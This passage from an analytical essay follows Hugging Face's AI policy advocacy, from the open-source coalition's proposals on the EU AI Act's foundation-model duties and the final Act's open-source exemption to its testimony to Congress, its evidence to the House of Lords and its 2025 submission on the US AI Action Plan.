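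3. Support the proposed AI Office, and have it work with open-source developers.
4. Let researchers do limited testing in real-world conditions under the research exemption.
5. Set proportional requirements for foundation models.

The second and fifth requests mattered most to the Hub. Parliament had already exempted most free and open-source components, but not foundation models, and had written that sharing components on an open repository doesn't count as placing them on the market. The coalition's paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, estimated that several hundred open models met Parliament's definition of a foundation model. In the column *Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act*, Hugging Face's Muñoz Ferrandis (2023) argued that such models were becoming a commodity and that lawmakers needed a more tangible measure than how "powerful" a model is.

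The fourth recommendation was largely about public demos, which the coalition argued let people with few technical resources find a model's faults. Parliament's research exemption didn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The EU didn't follow the recommendation, since the Act it adopted in 2024 has the same restriction.

### Article 28b and volunteer projects

The coalition accepted much of Article 28b but thought four of its duties were impractical for volunteers:

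- **Quality management.** A quality management system needs a final product to set standards for, and staff who know both the law and the technology. A volunteer research project usually has neither.
- **Independent auditors.** Regulators could read this duty as requiring developers to hire outside specialists, which is expensive. The coalition added that open models are already easier for auditors to reach than closed ones.
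- **Energy logging.** Volunteers often train on someone else's computers, and only the owner can measure the power accurately. BigScience trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer.
- **Ten years of record-keeping.** An informal group may not last that long, and it's unclear who would be responsible for the files. EleutherAI had no legal entity for nearly three years.

The first and last objections are the strongest, because they concern things a loose group of volunteers can't do at a reasonable cost. The energy objection is weaker. EleutherAI had scored 19 out of 20 on data and computing in the Stanford assessment, which covered energy use, so at least one volunteer project had reported most of what the assessors wanted. The coalition also didn't follow through on its objection about auditors, since it included the clause it had criticised, Article 28b(2)(a), among the duties it wanted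 for everyone.

### Two tiers of duties

The coalition proposed to split Article 28b. Anyone who put a foundation model into service or on the market would have baseline duties on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. The remaining duties, including quality management and the ten-year archive, would apply only to some models. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), the announcement by the think tank Open Future, limited these further duties to commercial activity. The full paper added a second criterion, a threshold that the AI Office would set and review, so that the further duties could also apply to a very large noncommercial model in service.

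Suppose a volunteer group trains a language model on donated computers and releases it for research, much as EleutherAI did with its Pythia models. Suppose also that a company sells access to a closed chatbot with millions of users.

| | Volunteer research model | Large commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's draft | All of Article 28b | All of Article 28b |
| Coalition's proposal | Baseline duties, if the group puts the model into service | Baseline duties and the rest of Article 28b |
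| Final Act | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, if the model is large enough to count | The same two duties, documentation for regulators and customers, and further duties if the model poses systemic risk |

The coalition's treatment of the volunteers is less clear than the table suggests. Its second recommendation was that uploading a model to a public repository should not count as placing it on the market or putting it into service. Read literally, the two proposals together would impose no duties, even on documentation, for a model offered only as a download from the Hub. Open Future wrote that the paper "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption", so the coalition presumably wanted the baseline to apply to such models, but its wording didn't ensure that.

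### What open models owe under the final Act

The final Act speaks of general-purpose AI models rather than foundation models. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text, gives their providers four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and show it to regulators on request.
2. Give information to companies that build the model into their own systems.
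3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content they trained the model on.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All of them still need the copyright policy and the training summary, because an open release may reveal little about the training data, as the European Commission (2025) explained in its guidelines.

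The coalition wanted the duty to provide technical documentation to apply to all foundation models, but lawmakers created an exemption for open developers. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The Commission expects the information on use to cover at least inputs and outputs, capabilities, and limitations, which amounts to a short model card. Many developers had been publishing less than that. In 2022, only 39% of the cards for the Hub's hundred most downloaded models had a limitations section. The guidelines don't require test results for the exemption.

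A developer also loses the exemption if its licence allows only research or noncommercial use, or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 2 licence has such a user threshold. Gating can be compatible with the exemption if it's a reasonable security check and doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country. It's less clear whether the "responsible AI" licences that Hugging Face promotes qualify. The Commission says that a licence must generally permit any use, but it accepts proportionate restrictions where a use would pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights. Lawyers will probably have to check these licences clause by clause.

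Much of the rest depends on how much computation was used to train a model. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than about 10²³ operations is general-purpose, and that one trained with more than 10²⁵ has the high-impact capabilities that make it a systemic risk. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A volunteer-built model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would need about 8.4 × 10²² operations, just under the first threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 3.6 × 10²⁵, well over the second.

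Developers of models above the second threshold lose the open-source exemption and owe all four duties. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the additional ones: adversarial testing, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity. The Commission can also order a developer to recall a model from the market. For an open-weight model, a recall could stop further official distribution but wouldn't delete the copies people already have.

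The Commission disagreed with the coalition about repositories, and treats the first upload of a general-purpose model to a public hub as placing it on the market. But it says the provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the company that hosts the repository. People who fine-tune someone else's model from the Hub usually are not providers either. As a rough guide, they become providers only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and the Commission expects few to do so for now.

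The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to models for testing, and fine a provider €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

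The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, took effect a few days before enforcement began. It moved the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The official text shows no amendment to Article 53, so the open-source exemption stands.

Parliament had a version of that exemption before the coalition published its paper, so it would be a mistake to credit Hugging Face with it. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* describes years of separate lobbying, including a speech in Brussels in which GitHub's chief executive argued for exempting developers.

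### Who gains, and who is left with the gap

Hugging Face's business depends on people who upload models, so it had a commercial reason to want light legal duties for them. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had a similar reason. But four of the six signatories were nonprofits, and volunteer projects do face difficulties, even if a company benefits from pointing them out.

The more serious objection concerns companies that build on open models. If a firm uses an exempt model to build a tool that sorts job applications, a high-risk use under the Act, it is responsible for the tool, but the model's developer doesn't have to tell the firm how the model was tested. The coalition defended this arrangement by comparing it with open-source software, where the manufacturer is responsible for every component in its product and volunteer developers don't have to help.

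The comparison is imperfect, according to the same paper, because programmers can usually work out how ordinary software behaves from its source code. To understand an AI system, they also need to know how its developers trained it, which they can't easily see in the finished system. Hugging Face had warned the NTIA of a similar problem a month earlier, when it argued against assessing only the deployed product.

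The coalition could answer the charge that it wanted to escape regulation by pointing to the baseline duties it proposed. It had also written that openness and transparency aren't sufficient alone, and that AI needs standards, oversight and clear liability. Under the baseline, the firm with the hiring tool could have relied on the model developer's technical documentation and risk assessment. Under the final Act, it may have only the usage information. The gap is therefore a better argument against the exemption lawmakers wrote than against the one the coalition proposed.

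### The requests to Congress

Delangue had three main requests for American lawmakers. The first was to regulate uses of AI in particular sectors rather than AI in general. When Lucas asked how Congress could avoid stifling innovation, Delangue compared AI to software and said the important thing was to regulate "the final use cases", according to the record of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

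Federal policy at first moved closer to the position of Matheny, who doubted that anyone could know the uses in advance. In his opening statement, he had suggested that companies report very large training runs, such as those above 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the same reporting threshold. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the reporting requirement, and Hugging Face lists a comment on it among its filings. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. That removed a general requirement on models but didn't create the sector-by-sector rules Delangue had described.

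Delangue's second request was for NIST to get more funding and more capacity to write "profiles", which adapt its AI Risk Management Framework to widely used kinds of system, such as language models. Matheny also asked for NIST resources. NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024, after a consultation that included Hugging Face. It is close to what Delangue wanted, though it covers generative AI as a whole. His testimony is unlikely to have prompted it, because the Commerce Department announced a NIST working group on such guidance on the day of the hearing. Congress, however, cut NIST's overall budget by about a tenth for 2024.

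The third request was for the National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, a shared pool of computing power, data and tools for researchers who can't afford their own. Hugging Face had backed it the previous summer in its *Comments on U.S. National AI Research Resource Interim Report* (2022). Delangue recommended that researchers get access to AI systems as well as hardware. Farshchi, whose firm had invested in Hugging Face, also asked Congress to authorise and fund the resource. He hoped it would help startups get computing power without depending on Google, Microsoft or Amazon, so he and Hugging Face had a business interest in it as well as a public one.

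The National Science Foundation launched a NAIRR pilot in January 2024, and Hugging Face joined it. MeriTalk later reported more than 150 awards for work ranging from cybersecurity to wildfire detection. In March 2025, Hugging Face was still asking the government to "fully implement and expand" the pilot, so its request had only partly succeeded by then.

### The evidence to the House of Lords

Hugging Face's evidence to the Lords committee, dated 1 September 2023, combined its American and European requests. The company said it supported the British government's "pro-innovation" approach and recommended transparency guidance, access and legal protection for researchers, and public computing infrastructure modelled partly on NAIRR. The government had already promised an AI research computing resource in its March 2023 budget.

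The company suggested that binding rules set requirements in proportion to a system's sector, risk and popularity. Delangue's position in June had not included popularity. A widely used model can do harm in many sectors at once, and a regulator could act on its popularity without first knowing every use. The company also suggested requiring model documentation, such as model cards, and asked officials to consult open-source developers when designing exemptions.

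The evidence was more balanced about releasing models than Delangue's spoken opening statement. The company acknowledged that a fully open model "risks misuse", and that a hosted model lets its owner gather feedback, although it can still produce disinformation.

### From ethical openness to American leadership

In February 2025 the Trump White House asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. In its March response, Hugging Face (2025) repeated several of its 2023 requests. It called for expanding NAIRR and for strong documentation standards, and it praised NIST's framework. Two of the response's three authors, Jernite and Solaiman, had also written the company's comment to the NTIA.

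Hugging Face's reasons had changed more than its requests. In 2023 Delangue had presented documentation as a means of accountability. In 2025 the company compared model cards to a software bill of materials, the list of components that security teams use to find vulnerable code. It argued that open-weight models are useful in the most sensitive settings because organisations can run them on isolated networks. New sections covered energy efficiency and the cost of training data. The company said data costs were approaching or overtaking computing costs as publishers signed licensing deals with large developers.

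Delangue's 2023 written testimony discussed ethical openness, bias and malicious users. The submission mentions none of these, and it doesn't repeat his call to regulate by use. The company was probably choosing arguments its readers would welcome, as most organisations do when they write to a new government. But leaving out malicious users made the case for open models look easier to make than the company knew it was.

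The economic claims were also bolder. Hugging Face wrote that $4 billion invested in open systems could generate $8 trillion in value, a 2,000-fold return, but gave no reason to expect the same return from the next $4 billion spent on AI. In one passage it said its OlympicCoder model was better than Anthropic's latest Claude model at difficult mathematics, and in another it said the model was better at coding. Beating a general model at one specialised task is weak evidence for the broader claim that open models had caught up with closed ones.

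The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, encouraged open-source and open-weight models, partly for their geopolitical value, but let developers decide whether to release their models openly. It also supported a lasting organisation to run NAIRR and proposed that NIST lead work on standards in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture. The standards proposal brought federal policy closer to Delangue's sector-by-sector approach, although its main purpose was to speed up adoption.

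Other parts of the plan were further from the company's position. The plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. In 2023, Delangue had praised NIST's work on bias and asked for better ways to measure environmental impact. The White House had received more than 10,000 comments, so the points of agreement don't show that Hugging Face influenced the plan.

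In early 2026, Hugging Face answered federal requests for comment on scientific research, the security of AI agents, and recruiting for the Genesis Mission, a government programme to use AI in science. Their titles suggest that none of these requests concerned how to regulate AI's uses in particular sectors.
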